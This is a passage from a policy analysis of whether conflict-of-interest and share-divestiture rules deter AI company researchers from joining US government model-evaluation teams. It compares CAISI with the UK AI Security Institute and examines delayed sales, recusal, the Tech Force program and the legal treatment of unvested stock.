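| Normal maximum technical salary | $195,200 (2025) | £145,000, about $189,000 |
| Foreign citizens in technical jobs | Mostly ineligible | Almost all nationalities eligible |
| Publication | Halted by August 2026 | Offered to recruits |
| Sale of shares | The agency may order it, and the official gets the market price | The department may order it, and the former chair got a price fixed at his appointment |

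(The dollar figure assumes $1.30 to the pound.)

#### Rules on shares

The British rules are not clearly looser. The Civil Service Management Code, which sets civil servants' general terms of employment, requires them to declare shareholdings that they could use their official position to benefit, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. The department therefore has much the same discretion as a US agency has under the federal ethics regulations. The institute's adverts for technical staff don't mention shares, so they don't show how it uses that discretion for an ordinary evaluator.

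It treated its first chair strictly. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies when he took the post in June 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he agreed to give up the investments that conflicted with the role, and sold his shares in Anthropic and two other companies within the role's scope. He received the shares' June 2023 price regardless of their value when sold, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from his stake in a fourth company, Stability AI.

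An American official usually gets the market price on the day of the sale. If Theo's $4 million of shares rose by 50% before he found a buyer, he would receive $6 million under the US rules but only $4 million on Hogarth's terms. He would miss any growth after the sale under either system, but the British terms are harsher on someone who cannot sell quickly, and people at private AI companies usually can't.

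Britain applied more lenient rules to another adviser, Matt Clifford, who sat on the institute's advisory board and became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists dozens of private companies in which he kept shares. The adviser's job barred him from making new AI investments, and he needed permission to change the size of his existing ones. If he sold, the department could stop him from keeping any gain made since his appointment. He also had to step aside from matters affecting his finances and try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, within six months.

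Clifford's terms come closer to letting an expert keep his shares, but his list of direct holdings does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. He was also an adviser with outside jobs, not a full-time evaluator. His case shows that the British government can be flexible about a broad portfolio, but not that an evaluator could keep a large stake in a company whose models she tests.

#### Who joined, and for what pay

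The AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from the frontier companies. Its website has named four executives below the chair. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. So at least two of the four, and probably three, had worked at a frontier company. None of them came from Anthropic, but according to the institute's September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*, its technical staff include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

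The institute hired them without paying more than the US government can. Most of its technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, and the top of that range is slightly below the American ceiling. At the highest grade, the total combines an ordinary civil service salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. Pay elsewhere in London is probably lower than in San Francisco, which would mean British recruits give up less money. Even so, a government can hire 100 technical people without matching what AI companies pay.

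The AI Security Institute has decided to pay more for its most senior researcher, evidently because it thought its usual pay would not attract the person it wanted. Its June 2026 advert, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000 (about $300,000 to $310,000), well above the most that an American official can normally earn in salary and bonuses.

The UK's AI Security Institute also has access to far more candidates than CAISI. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. The advertised Research Scientist post on chemical and biological risks requires a level of vetting that is largely limited to UK nationals. But vetting varies by job, and not every job needs it, so a foreign researcher who could not work at CAISI could test models for the British government.

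Britain's hiring may also be quicker, but this is harder to establish. The September advert lists six stages, including a technical assessment and three interviews, but gives no timescale for them. Some candidates must also wait for a security check.

The institute's leadership has also changed. It advertised both of its top jobs in June 2026, and its careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist. But it has long-term funding commitments and had built a large team before those changes, so a new recruit has less reason to fear that the institute will disappear.

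#### What the comparison shows

Britain's recruiting success is weak evidence that looser share rules attract researchers, because its rules may not be looser. It made its chair sell shares on harsher terms than American officials face, and its rules for ordinary staff are not known. The institute's account of its executives also omits what shares they owned when they joined. If they owned few, their recruitment would not show how people like Theo respond to a forced sale.

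The British institute pays similar salaries to CAISI but has five times as many technical staff as CAISI has staff of any kind, which counts against the claim that low pay alone makes a government team small. The British institute also has more money for posts, more openness to foreigners, more stability and more opportunity to publish. London has a large supply of AI researchers because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A comparison of only two countries can't show how much each of these factors contributes.

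In November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no open technical jobs. This suggests that its budget or plans, rather than a lack of applicants, limited its size at the time, though it may have been between hiring rounds.

### How to separate the causes

Agencies seem to have trouble hiring even good researchers who own no AI shares, which suggests that divestiture isn't the main obstacle. LawAI's interviewees described shortages in several fields, including the overlap between AI and biology, where many experts work in universities and probably own no stock in AI companies. The interviewees blamed hiring procedures that favor traditional credentials and the scarcity of people with skills in both fields.

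The shortage is also older than the rise in share prices. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, warned of an alarming lack of AI talent in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It blamed uncompetitive salaries and slow clearances, among other things. OpenAI was then worth a small fraction of what it is now, and Anthropic had only just been founded, so forced sales of their stock can't have caused that shortage.

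The Department of Homeland Security, however, hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and the new Tech Force, which recruits technologists for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Many people without AI company shares are therefore available for some technical jobs. But few of them will have worked on a frontier model, and a number of the AI Corps recruits have since left. Agencies may fill general technology jobs easily and still struggle to find evaluators for reasons unrelated to shares.

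These findings make it unlikely that divestiture is the main cause of the government's general shortage of AI experts. They are much weaker evidence about experts from the frontier companies, who were few in 2021 and are the most likely to own valuable stock.

#### People who can sell, or already have

If the rules are a serious obstacle, researchers from those companies who can easily sell their shares, or already have, should join the government more often than those who can't. Google offers one test, because its parent company has been listed for years and its shares are easy to sell. If difficulty selling keeps people away, CAISI should have hired more people from Google, relative to the number of suitable researchers there, than from OpenAI or from Anthropic before its listing.

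Some of the British executives had worked at Google DeepMind, which loosely fits this pattern. But Leung came from OpenAI, and three people are far too few to establish a pattern. CAISI, with about 20 staff, would also be too small a sample. If five of them had come from frontier companies, three from Google and one each from the others, chance could easily explain the difference. Combining records from several agencies and the British institute would give a more reliable answer.

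Comparing people who have already sold their stock with colleagues who kept theirs would better test whether missing future growth is the obstacle. Both groups face the same pay cut, hiring delays and politics, but only the second would have to divest. If those who had sold joined the government much more often than colleagues of similar wealth and seniority, divestiture would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who sell early may already be planning to leave or may have less faith in the company. None of the sources on CAISI or the British institute reports how many recruits had sold their shares before applying.

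#### Comparing the two countries over time

Share prices rose for researchers in both countries. Both bodies changed leaders, but CAISI went through more political upheaval. Its staff faced the threat of mass firings, and it lost two directors in about three months. Recruitment from the frontier companies should have become harder in both countries if rising share prices were the main problem, but mainly in the United States if the main problem was politics.

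The British figures are too rough to settle this. The institute described its technical team as 100 people in August 2025 and as more than 100 in June 2026, so the team grew little, if at all. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, which made staff shares far more valuable. That could explain the lack of clear growth, but so could a limited budget. It would help to know how many people from frontier companies applied to each body every year and how many accepted an offer.

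#### Why the causes don't simply add up

Even good data might not show how much of the shortage each cause explains, because fixing one problem can change the size of another. In the earlier example, ten of 100 suitable researchers would join if they could keep their shares, but only four would if they had to sell. Higher pay might raise the first number to 30. If the newcomers were as reluctant to sell as the original ten, only 12 of the 30 would join under the existing rule, and the number it deters would rise from six to 18. If the newcomers were mostly young researchers with no stock, the rule would still deter only about six.

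The second outcome seems more likely, because a higher federal salary matters most to people without much stock. Better pay could then fill CAISI's posts without attracting the experienced researchers it most wants. Britain's chief research officer job is a small test of this. The institute raised the salary far above its normal range, but a researcher with $44 million of stock would hardly notice the extra £90,000 or so a year. The higher salary may have been enough if the job went to someone from a university. But if the person hired sold a large stake in an AI company to take the job, neither pay nor divestiture can deter people at that level as strongly as one would expect from the figures.

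## Could experts keep their shares at first and sell them later?

An agency can already let an expert join while holding shares in an AI company and sell them later. The usual 90-day period for a directed sale starts only when the agency orders the sale (eCFR). CAISI could therefore hire Theo, give him work that doesn't involve his old company, and order the sale a year later. Deferring the sale works well for some jobs but poorly for testing his old company's models, because Theo has to stay out of that work while he owns the shares.

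### The case for selling at once

Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who owns shares in one of them has a stake in much of what the center finds. If a bad test result cut the value of Theo's $4 million in shares by 5%, he would lose $200,000, slightly more than the 2025 annual pay ceiling for most federal technical staff.

Theo would also have many chances to influence a result without being dishonest. An evaluator chooses how hard to push against a model's safeguards, how many times to repeat a dangerous request, and whether an ambiguous answer counts as real help to a weapon builder. The Congressional Research Service says the concern is that a financial stake could affect an official's judgment "even subtly or unconsciously", and Theo couldn't disclose a bias he didn't know he had.

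Recusal keeps him out of the tests, but he may still influence them. His colleagues may use questions he wrote, ask his advice about a method, or feel awkward about a finding that would cost him money. A company that did badly in a test could dismiss the result by pointing out that someone on the team owned a rival's stock. Selling the shares removes all of these problems, and an ethics official can confirm a sale much more easily than she can confirm that someone stayed out of a conversation.

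Recusal also uses up a scarce post. Suppose Theo's team carries out ten evaluations in a year:

| Evaluation | Number | Lost if only matters naming his company count | Lost if rivals' matters count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| His old company's model alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Several companies' models, including his old company's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A rival's model alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A university's specialized biology model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
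| Total | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Theo loses half his work under the narrow reading of the conflict rules and nearly all of it under the broad one. Ines would lose more because of her husband's shares. If two of the four rival models came from her husband's company, she would lose seven evaluations even under the narrow reading.

CAISI's budget covers few people, so hiring Theo, who could do only five of the ten evaluations, may mean turning away the next-best candidate, who could do all ten. Theo would have to be about twice as useful on each evaluation as that candidate to be worth hiring.

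### Do shareholdings sway officials' decisions?

Some evidence suggests that they do, and the most relevant study concerns rivals. Peterson's *The Outer Limits of Bureaucratic Neutrality* (2016) examined more than 900 cases that the National Labor Relations Board decided between 2011 and 2014. The board rules on disputes between employers and workers or their unions. Its members must recuse themselves if they own stock in the employer, but may hear the case if they own stock in other companies in the same industry. Theo is in roughly the same position when he tests a rival's model under the narrow reading.

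The board randomly assigns three of its five members to each case. Peterson compared their votes with the stocks on their financial disclosure forms. In his statistical model, a member with no stock in an employer's industry had a slightly better than 20% chance of siding with the employer, while a member with $1 million in that industry had a chance of under 4%. Peterson concludes that members punished the competitors of companies they had invested in.

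The result is less secure than the random selection suggests, because only the assignment of members to cases was random, not their stock ownership. Only a few people served on the board in those years, and if those with the most stock also happened to be the most sympathetic to unions, the same pattern would appear. Peterson adjusted for party and total wealth, which removes only part of this problem. He also would have counted opposite results as self-interest, since members might rule against an industry's employers to hurt competitors or in favor of them to set helpful precedents. Finally, a penalty against one hotel does very little for someone who owns shares in another.

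The last of these weaknesses is smaller in AI. If a test delayed one company's best model by three months, many of its customers could switch to only two or three other companies. In a later law review article, Peterson calls conflicts of this kind "penumbral", meaning that the official has no stake in the company directly affected but could still gain or lose. He recommends that federal law cover them expressly. The broad reading would then apply to Theo, and he could not take part in nine out of ten evaluations.

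Studies of politicians are also hard to interpret because people often own shares in things they believe in. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking links politicians' votes on the 2008 bank bailout to their holdings. Its researchers tried to separate the influence of money from that of belief by using details such as whether a politician had worked in finance. Theo may think well of his old company because he trusts the people who built its safeguards. A prompt sale would remove the bias that comes from owning shares, but he would still trust those people.

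Many officials do keep conflicting shares. Federal Times (2022) reported that the Wall Street Journal had counted more than 2,600 officials who disclosed stock in companies lobbying their agencies, which included the Commerce Department. They made up more than one in five of the senior employees the newspaper reviewed. These officials could have gained from their agencies' decisions, but the count doesn't measure how many decisions changed as a result.

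None of this research covers technical testing. A second evaluator can rerun a test, so an agency has a better chance of catching bias in a test result than in a vote or a judge's decision. But rerunning tests takes staff, and CAISI has few.

### Officials who kept their holdings

#### Scott Kupor and Robinhood

A holding that looks harmless when an official takes office can become a conflict later. Before his confirmation in 2025, Scott Kupor, director of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), agreed to sell dozens of investments, but the agreement did not require him to sell his stake in Robinhood, a share-trading company. In December 2025, eight months after he signed the agreement, OPM launched Tech Force, its recruitment program for technologists, with Robinhood as a partner. NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026) reported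 that Kupor named the company in an interview promoting the program. On 18 June 2026 he sold Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million.

On 21 August, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) filed a complaint, *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026), asking OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor broke section 208 or the impartiality rules. OPM had told NOTUS in July that Kupor had accepted every sale and recusal the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) proposed, and that OGE had not suggested selling his Robinhood holdings because OPM has no financial relationship with the company. No finding by the inspector general appears to be public.

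OPM's answer explains why Kupor could keep the shares at first, but not what happened after Robinhood became a partner. Section 208 can apply whether or not the company does business with the agency. Kupor's better defense may be that joining a recruitment program has no predictable effect on Robinhood's finances. An evaluator who kept shares in an AI company could rarely say that about a test of the company's model. An agency that lets recruits keep shares would need to review those holdings each time the recruits' duties change, and CREW asks whether OPM ever did such a review for Kupor.

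The date of his sale made a large difference to what he received. Robinhood closed at $108.15 that day, up from the year's low of $65.16 on 30 March, and by late July it was mostly trading between $85 and $95. Neither NOTUS nor CREW alleges that he used government information to choose the date. But an evaluator who could choose when to sell might know about a bad test result before investors did. She could avoid suspicion of trading on it by setting her sale dates before her first day and giving a broker instructions that she can't change.

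#### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks kept far more than Kupor did, and he had written permission. Sacks is a venture capitalist who became President Trump's part-time adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. A White House waiver of 5 March 2025, quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, let him work on policy for the crypto industry as a whole. By then, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold much of what they owned. Their crypto sales totaled more than $200 million, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He was also selling stakes in AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a second White House memo that Axios (2025) reported in June.

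Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called his permissions "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and let him profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at substantial cost to himself, and that OGE had approved the waivers.

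Outsiders had trouble judging who was right. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee objected that nobody could verify the factual claims in the March waiver, because Sacks's financial disclosure was not public. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Warren (2025) asked him whether he had also worked more days than a temporary appointee is allowed to. By July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chairing the president's science council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

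Theo would need a broader waiver than the one Sacks received in March. That waiver covered industry-wide policy, and a test of one company's model is a matter involving a specific party. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (July 2026) described a closer parallel, a waiver that let a Securities and Exchange Commission investigator, whose name the government redacted, hold stock in companies under investigation. The waiver alarmed ethics experts. CAISI could expect a similar reaction if it let Theo test his old company's models while he owned $4 million of its shares, and the company's rivals would have good reason to complain.

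### Ways to delay a sale

It isn't clear whether anyone has published a detailed plan for letting government AI staff sell their shares later. The options below are drawn from existing ethics rules and from how AI companies let people sell shares. Under each option, the expert bears the risk of price changes until the shares are sold.

| When the expert sells | What the expert risks | How long recusal lasts | Authority needed |
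|---|---|---|---|
| Within the usual three months | A short period of price changes | Up to three months | The ordinary rules |
| In stages | Price changes on a shrinking holding | Until the last stage, or until a listed holding is small enough to be exempt | A later order to sell, or a hardship extension |
| At the next tender offer | An unknown wait, at a price and on terms the company arranges | Until the offer, or longer if it has a limit per person | The same |
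| After a listing and lock-up | Price changes until the shares unlock | Until enough shares unlock, perhaps more than a year | The same |
| At the end of service | Price changes for the whole term | The whole term | None, if the agency accepts the recusal |

#### Who can allow more time

Only the agency can extend the 90 days for unusual hardship. FedSmith's *Memo on Regulations from Office of Government Ethics* (2007) reproduces OGE's advice that a union can't negotiate a longer period. For the three-month deadline in ethics agreements, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lets OGE or the agency's ethics official make exceptions for hardship. The rule still set the same limit in February 2026, according to the regulations website CustomsMobile.

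A natural reason to grant an extension is that nobody may lawfully buy the shares yet. Missing out on future growth is a much weaker reason, because everyone who sells shares faces the same loss, so it isn't unusual.

An agency that wants to give Theo a year for that reason would do better to delay its divestiture order. He could then still use a certificate of divestiture. But he would have to recuse himself in the meantime, so the agency must have enough other work for him.

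#### Waiting for a date that someone else sets

If Theo waited for a tender offer, he would depend on a company that his colleagues are testing, because the company decides when to hold the offer and who may take part. He also might not be able to sell all his shares. OpenAI's 2024 limit for former employees could have left him with half of them, which would still have disqualified him.

Waiting for a listing carries a similar risk, as OpenAI's postponement shows. An agency could agree to wait for the listing but set a deadline, after which Theo would have to move to other work or leave. A lock-up is easier to plan around. Anthropic has published when its shares unlock, so an ethics official could write those dates into an agreement.

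#### Selling in stages or at the end

Selling in stages lowers the amount at stake but does little to reduce recusal. If Theo sold a quarter of his original shares every six months, after 18 months he would still have $1 million of them at today's price, which would still disqualify him. Selling in stages makes more sense if he would be doing other work until the last sale anyway.

Requiring a sale at the end of service would do even less to address the conflict. Theo would have the conflict throughout his government career and would sell just as the main conflict statute stopped applying to him. He would already have benefited from any growth in the shares during his service, so the agency would gain little by requiring the sale.

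#### Fixing the price at the start

Another possibility is to delay the sale but fix the price, as Britain did for Ian Hogarth, so that the official has nothing to gain or lose in the meantime. An American version would need a buyer who would agree on a price now and take the shares later, and the company would probably have to consent. This would help people who are willing to sell but can't yet, but not those who want to keep the shares' future growth, because they would give it up from the first day.

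A blind trust, in which an independent trustee controls the investments, doesn't avoid the problem. Theo would know what he had put into it, so he would have to stay out of matters affecting his old company until the trustee had sold nearly all of the shares.

#### Making sure the sale happens

Someone has to enforce a promise to sell later. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), another watchdog group, alleged in a complaint that Gavin Kliger, an aide in the administration's cost-cutting drive, had kept up to $715,000 of stock that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bars its staff from owning. According to the complaint, while he held the stock he oversaw layoffs at the bureau that included the ethics officials who had advised him about possible conflicts. Standing instructions to a broker would be safer because the sale would go ahead even if the ethics office lost its staff or influence.

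### How much does a delay save, and what does it cost?

The longer Theo waits to sell, the more of the growth he keeps and the longer he has a conflict. The table covers two years and 20 evaluations. The amounts are before tax and are based on the assumptions that his shares steadily double or halve over that time, that he can sell on the date shown, and that he reinvests the money at 7% a year.

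It also allows for the one-year impartiality rule, which applies to his old company's models whether or not he has sold.

| When Theo sells | Wealth if the shares double | Wealth if they halve | Evaluations he can do, narrow reading | Evaluations he can do, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $4.58 million | $4.58 million | 15 | 15 |
| After three months | $4.91 million | $4.13 million | 15 | 14 |
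| After one year | $6.05 million | $3.03 million | 15 | 11 |
| A quarter every six months | $6.57 million | $2.80 million | 10 | 2 |
| At the end of two years | $8.00 million | $2.00 million | 10 | 2 |

If the shares double, waiting the usual three months to sell leaves him about $330,000 better off than selling at once, which is only a tenth of what the forced sale would have cost him. Waiting the full two years avoids the whole loss, but he can then do at most half of the evaluations.

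A one-year delay is the best compromise. On the narrow reading, CAISI loses no work by allowing it, because the impartiality rule would have kept Theo off the same five evaluations. He keeps about 43% of the growth he would otherwise have missed. But if CAISI had planned to lift the impartiality restriction because it needed him on his old company's models that year, it would lose those five evaluations. On the broad reading, it loses four evaluations of rivals' models either way.

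Even then, a year's delay might not persuade Theo to join. He would still miss $1.95 million if the shares doubled, and a researcher who expects very rapid AI progress may expect larger gains in the second year. If the shares halved, the delay would leave him about $1.55 million worse off than selling at once. Apart from any tax advantage, a year's delay is worth little on average to someone who could have sold fairly priced shares on the first day.

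The delay is worth much more to people who can't sell yet. Former OpenAI employees and most former Anthropic employees could join the agency while they waited for a chance to sell. Without the delay, the agency might not be able to hire them. A few founders would also benefit, such as the one in the earlier example who was a year short of a $952,000 tax saving.

### Which jobs can wait

Delaying the sale works best in jobs that rarely involve a particular AI company. Theo could help a department use AI in its own offices, as members of the Homeland Security AI Corps do, or study how to measure dangerous AI abilities without testing any specific company's model. He could move to evaluations after he had sold his shares. The agency would get a year of useful work from him, and he would know the sale date before he accepted the job.

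Delayed sales also work better in a large team. Suppose a test for biological risks needs three specialists and the center employs four. If two of them can't take part because they own shares in the company that built the model, the test can't go ahead. A team with 12 specialists could spare two. Britain's much larger institute could therefore offer delayed sales to more people than CAISI could.

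People in charge can't wait to sell in the same way, because almost everything passes through them. Brenda Fitzgerald, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, resigned in January 2018 after less than a year. According to Barajas (2018), in *CDC director resigns over 'complex financial interests'*, her department said that her investments required a recusal so broad that she couldn't do all of her job, and that she could not sell them "in a definitive time period". She was also under pressure over tobacco shares that, according to Peterson's law review article, she had traded a month after taking office. But a CAISI director with unsold AI shares would face the same recusal problem, as would anyone writing testing standards for the frontier companies.

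Letting experts sell later also works poorly for emergencies. An expert who serves for three weeks would leave before a 90-day deadline, so he might never have to sell. But he would have to recuse himself from matters involving his company for those three weeks, and the government may have called him because the emergency involved that company's model.

A delay wouldn't help Ines much either. She could sell her own shares after a year, but if her husband's company keeps granting him new RSUs, she will have a conflict of interest over its models for as long as he works there.

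## Can tours of duty let experts keep their shares?

A tour of duty is a fixed term of government service, usually one to four years, after which the person expects to return to other work. Since early 2026 the US government has let some people from technology companies serve without selling their shares or losing their unvested stock, but they have to stay out of matters affecting their company for the whole tour. That works for someone modernizing an agency's software, but it rules out much of an evaluator's work at CAISI. There is no sign yet that the arrangement has brought AI researchers to CAISI.

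### The US Tech Force

Tech Force offers these terms. OPM, the government's personnel office, launched the program on 15 December 2025 and wanted about 1,000 technologists in the first group, each serving one or two years. They would earn $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds*. Most would be young software engineers and data scientists, few of whom own much stock.

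The program also borrows experienced engineering managers from partner companies. They take unpaid leave, lead Tech Force teams as full-time federal employees and can then return to their old jobs. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters at the launch that these managers would not have to sell their stock.

MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* reported 37 partner companies in June 2026. ExecutiveGov's list of the original partners included OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google's public sector business. OPM added nine more in June, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Anthropic is on neither list.

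Most of the Tech Force's planned work has little to do with testing frontier models. LawAI's early 2026 analysis, *US Tech Force*, lists the planned projects as deploying AI in agencies, building applications, modernizing data and delivering digital services. LawAI argues that model evaluation would also fit the program, and that explicitly including it might attract better candidates.

#### Two remarks by Scott Kupor

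Kupor said at the launch that OPM had examined the conflict-of-interest issues and did not expect them to be "an impediment to getting people here". Less than three months later, he called one ethics statute an "existential challenge". In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) wrote that nearly everyone the program wanted from the private sector had substantial deferred pay, such as restricted stock units, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable".

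The two remarks concern different laws. In December, reporters asked about conflicts of interest, which recusal can deal with. In March, Kupor wrote about section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, and the Justice Department had just resolved that problem in his favor. But OPM did not send the department its written question until 19 January, five weeks after the launch, so his confidence in December was premature.

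Neither remark is good evidence that people were turning down government jobs. In December Kupor was promoting a new program, so he had reason to play down the obstacle. In March he was celebrating a legal success, so he had reason to play it up. Also, the loss he called existential was of unvested stock, which people lose because they resign, not because they have to divest.

### Section 209 and unvested stock

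Section 209 of Title 18 makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to receive any extra compensation for their government work from anyone but the government. The payer also commits a crime, and both can be fined or imprisoned. The law exists to stop officials from dividing their loyalty between the government and an outside payer.

A manager on leave whose RSUs keep vesting receives something valuable from a company while he works for the government. OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind executive agencies, whether this breaks the law. The office said in February that it generally doesn't, and gave its reasons on 3 March. The office's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) applies the statute to a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large, publicly traded technology company.

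Company A awarded this employee RSUs in December 2024. They vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and the only condition is that he stays employed there. In January 2026 he took unpaid leave and began a 12-month term at a federal agency, so four of the 12 instalments will vest during his government service. If the whole award was worth $600,000, he would receive $200,000 of stock that year, as much as the highest Tech Force salary.

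The stock is illegal only if it is compensation for his government work. The Office of Legal Counsel uses six factors to decide whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the two.

The first factor is whether the company and the agency have substantial dealings. Company A has a contract with the agency, which could be a problem if it took up much of a small agency's budget or brought in much of the company's revenue. Neither is likely for a large company with many customers.

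The second is whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf. He works on individual technology projects at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and doesn't make policy. OPM also told the office to assume that he would recuse himself from anything affecting Company A. Recusal would largely remove his ability to help the company and make its contract with the agency less of a concern.

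Third, the office considers whether the company says it is paying for government service. Companies rarely say so, and Tech Force's partners have to confirm that they aren't paying for it. The office gives this factor little weight because it is easy to satisfy.

The fourth factor is whether the circumstances suggest some other motive for the payment. RSUs reward past work and encourage people to stay, and Company A wants its employee back. The office is warier of discretionary awards. If Company A gave the employee extra stock around the time it nominated him for Tech Force, it might look like a payment for joining. The office therefore advises companies to make any discretionary awards before they decide whom to nominate. Granting him new RSUs during his service could also break the law.

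Fifth, it helps if people who don't work for the government get the same benefit. The best evidence would be that Company A had let stock vest for staff who took leave to do other jobs, such as teaching. Letting it vest during medical or parental leave counts for less, because companies often have to grant such leave. OPM warned that a policy giving people on public-service leave up to 13 months of health insurance might be a problem if staff on leave for other jobs didn't get it.

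The last factor is whether the company's payout is unrelated to government service. Company A fixed the amounts and dates in December 2024, more than a year before the employee's term began. He would receive the same stock if he had spent the year working at the company.

The office concluded that the arrangement is generally lawful. Its reasoning also covers stock options that vest based only on time and could apply to people outside Tech Force in similar circumstances.

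#### What the opinion leaves open

The opinion covers only unvested stock. Shares that an employee already owns fall under section 208, and the office simply assumed that the employee would recuse themselves under that section. The opinion therefore doesn't permit anyone to work on matters affecting a company whose shares they own, and an agency can still order them to sell.

OPM told the office that the typical recruit would be young, relatively inexperienced and on a standard pay package. But a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that OPM would probably use the decision mainly for the 100 or more managers it wanted from industry (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*). Senior people are more likely to have received stock at the company's discretion, and the office is worried about those awards. Senior people also have the most deferred pay to lose, as LawAI points out.

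The office did not consider start-ups, noting that they may use RSUs more to save on salaries than to retain staff and that their policies are less settled. OpenAI is far larger than most start-ups, but it is still private, so it does not match Company A. Many private companies also issue RSUs that vest only if the company is sold or listed. The opinion assumed that continued employment was the only condition, so it doesn't clearly cover those RSUs either.

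Google's researchers fit the model better because their parent company is large, publicly traded and diversified. Anthropic is now publicly traded too, but LawAI expects the managers to come mostly, and perhaps only, from partner companies.

### An evaluator on leave from an AI company

Suppose Theo, the researcher with $4 million of vested shares, takes two years' unpaid leave from a private AI company to test models at CAISI. The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning is less reassuring for him than for Company A's employee.

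CAISI is small and deals constantly with a few AI companies, including Theo's. In an earlier case, the office was comfortable with a payer that was one of an agency's 3,000 contractors and not among the 100 largest. The office suggests that it may be wise not to grant leave for work at an agency with which the company has an unusually strong relationship, although the law doesn't require this if the other factors are satisfied. Theo could also help his employer greatly by testing its models, so his case would depend heavily on recusal.

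His unvested stock could probably keep vesting lawfully if he recused himself fully and his company treated other staff on leave the same way. The table compares this with resigning and selling his shares at once. The comparison is based on the earlier assumptions about his team's work and his other investments, and on the assumption that his company's shares double over the two years.

| | Resigns and sells | Takes leave and keeps his shares |
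|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over two years | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| RSUs lost, at today's price | $2 million | None |
| Growth missed on vested shares, before tax | $3.42 million | None |
| Evaluations he can do in the first year | 5 | 5 on the narrow reading of the conflict rules, 1 on the broad reading |
| Evaluations he can do in the second year | 10 | 5 on the narrow reading, 1 on the broad reading |

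Taking leave would cut Theo's loss from $5.82 million to $400,000, which might well change his mind. But only $3.42 million of the saving comes from avoiding divestiture, and the other $2 million comes from the RSUs.

A one-year tour would suit CAISI better than a two-year one. On the narrow reading, the one-year impartiality rule would limit Theo to five evaluations in the first year whichever option he chose. On the broad reading, CAISI would still lose four evaluations that year if he took leave.

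Theo couldn't do more by selling his shares while on leave, because his employer's interests would still count as his own. Experts on leave therefore have to stay recused for the whole tour, which makes a program that relies on leave less flexible than one that lets them resign and sell later.

Even where the conflict rules allowed Theo to test a rival's model, the rival might not allow it. Testing is voluntary, and an evaluator can learn things about an unreleased model that would be useful to a competitor, such as the company Theo would return to. LawAI expects disputes over access to rivals' intellectual property when company staff work for the government. CAISI could promise to keep Theo away from sensitive material, but he could then work on even fewer evaluations.

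A leave of absence, like a delayed sale, would work better in a job that didn't involve particular companies' models. The government would then gain an expert but would still lack a model evaluator.

### Who has joined Tech Force?

About 500 Tech Force engineers had started work by 17 November 2026, half of OPM's target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM had aimed to reach its target by September. An OPM spokesperson said that agencies were eager for such people and that the program would reach its goal.

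Managers on leave were harder to find or slower to place. OPM was looking for more than 100 in March. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that none had started by late May, although the program's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected the first within a week and said that "15 plus" were in the pipeline. The first manager went to OPM, but Hennecken wasn't able to name the manager's employer. By June, FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* reported only a "small number" of managers.

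OPM does not appear to have published how many of the 500 are company staff on leave, how many came from AI labs, or whether any work at CAISI. The first manager's case shows that at least one person has used the leave arrangement, but not that an AI researcher has.

Kupor's "existential challenge" was gone by early March, yet almost three months later the program had only about 15 candidates for more than 100 manager places. This might suggest that unvested stock was never the main obstacle, but there are other possible explanations. Hennecken said the next step was to match those candidates with agencies, so at least some willing managers were waiting for the government. Others may have needed longer to arrange leave, or their companies may not have wanted to lose them.

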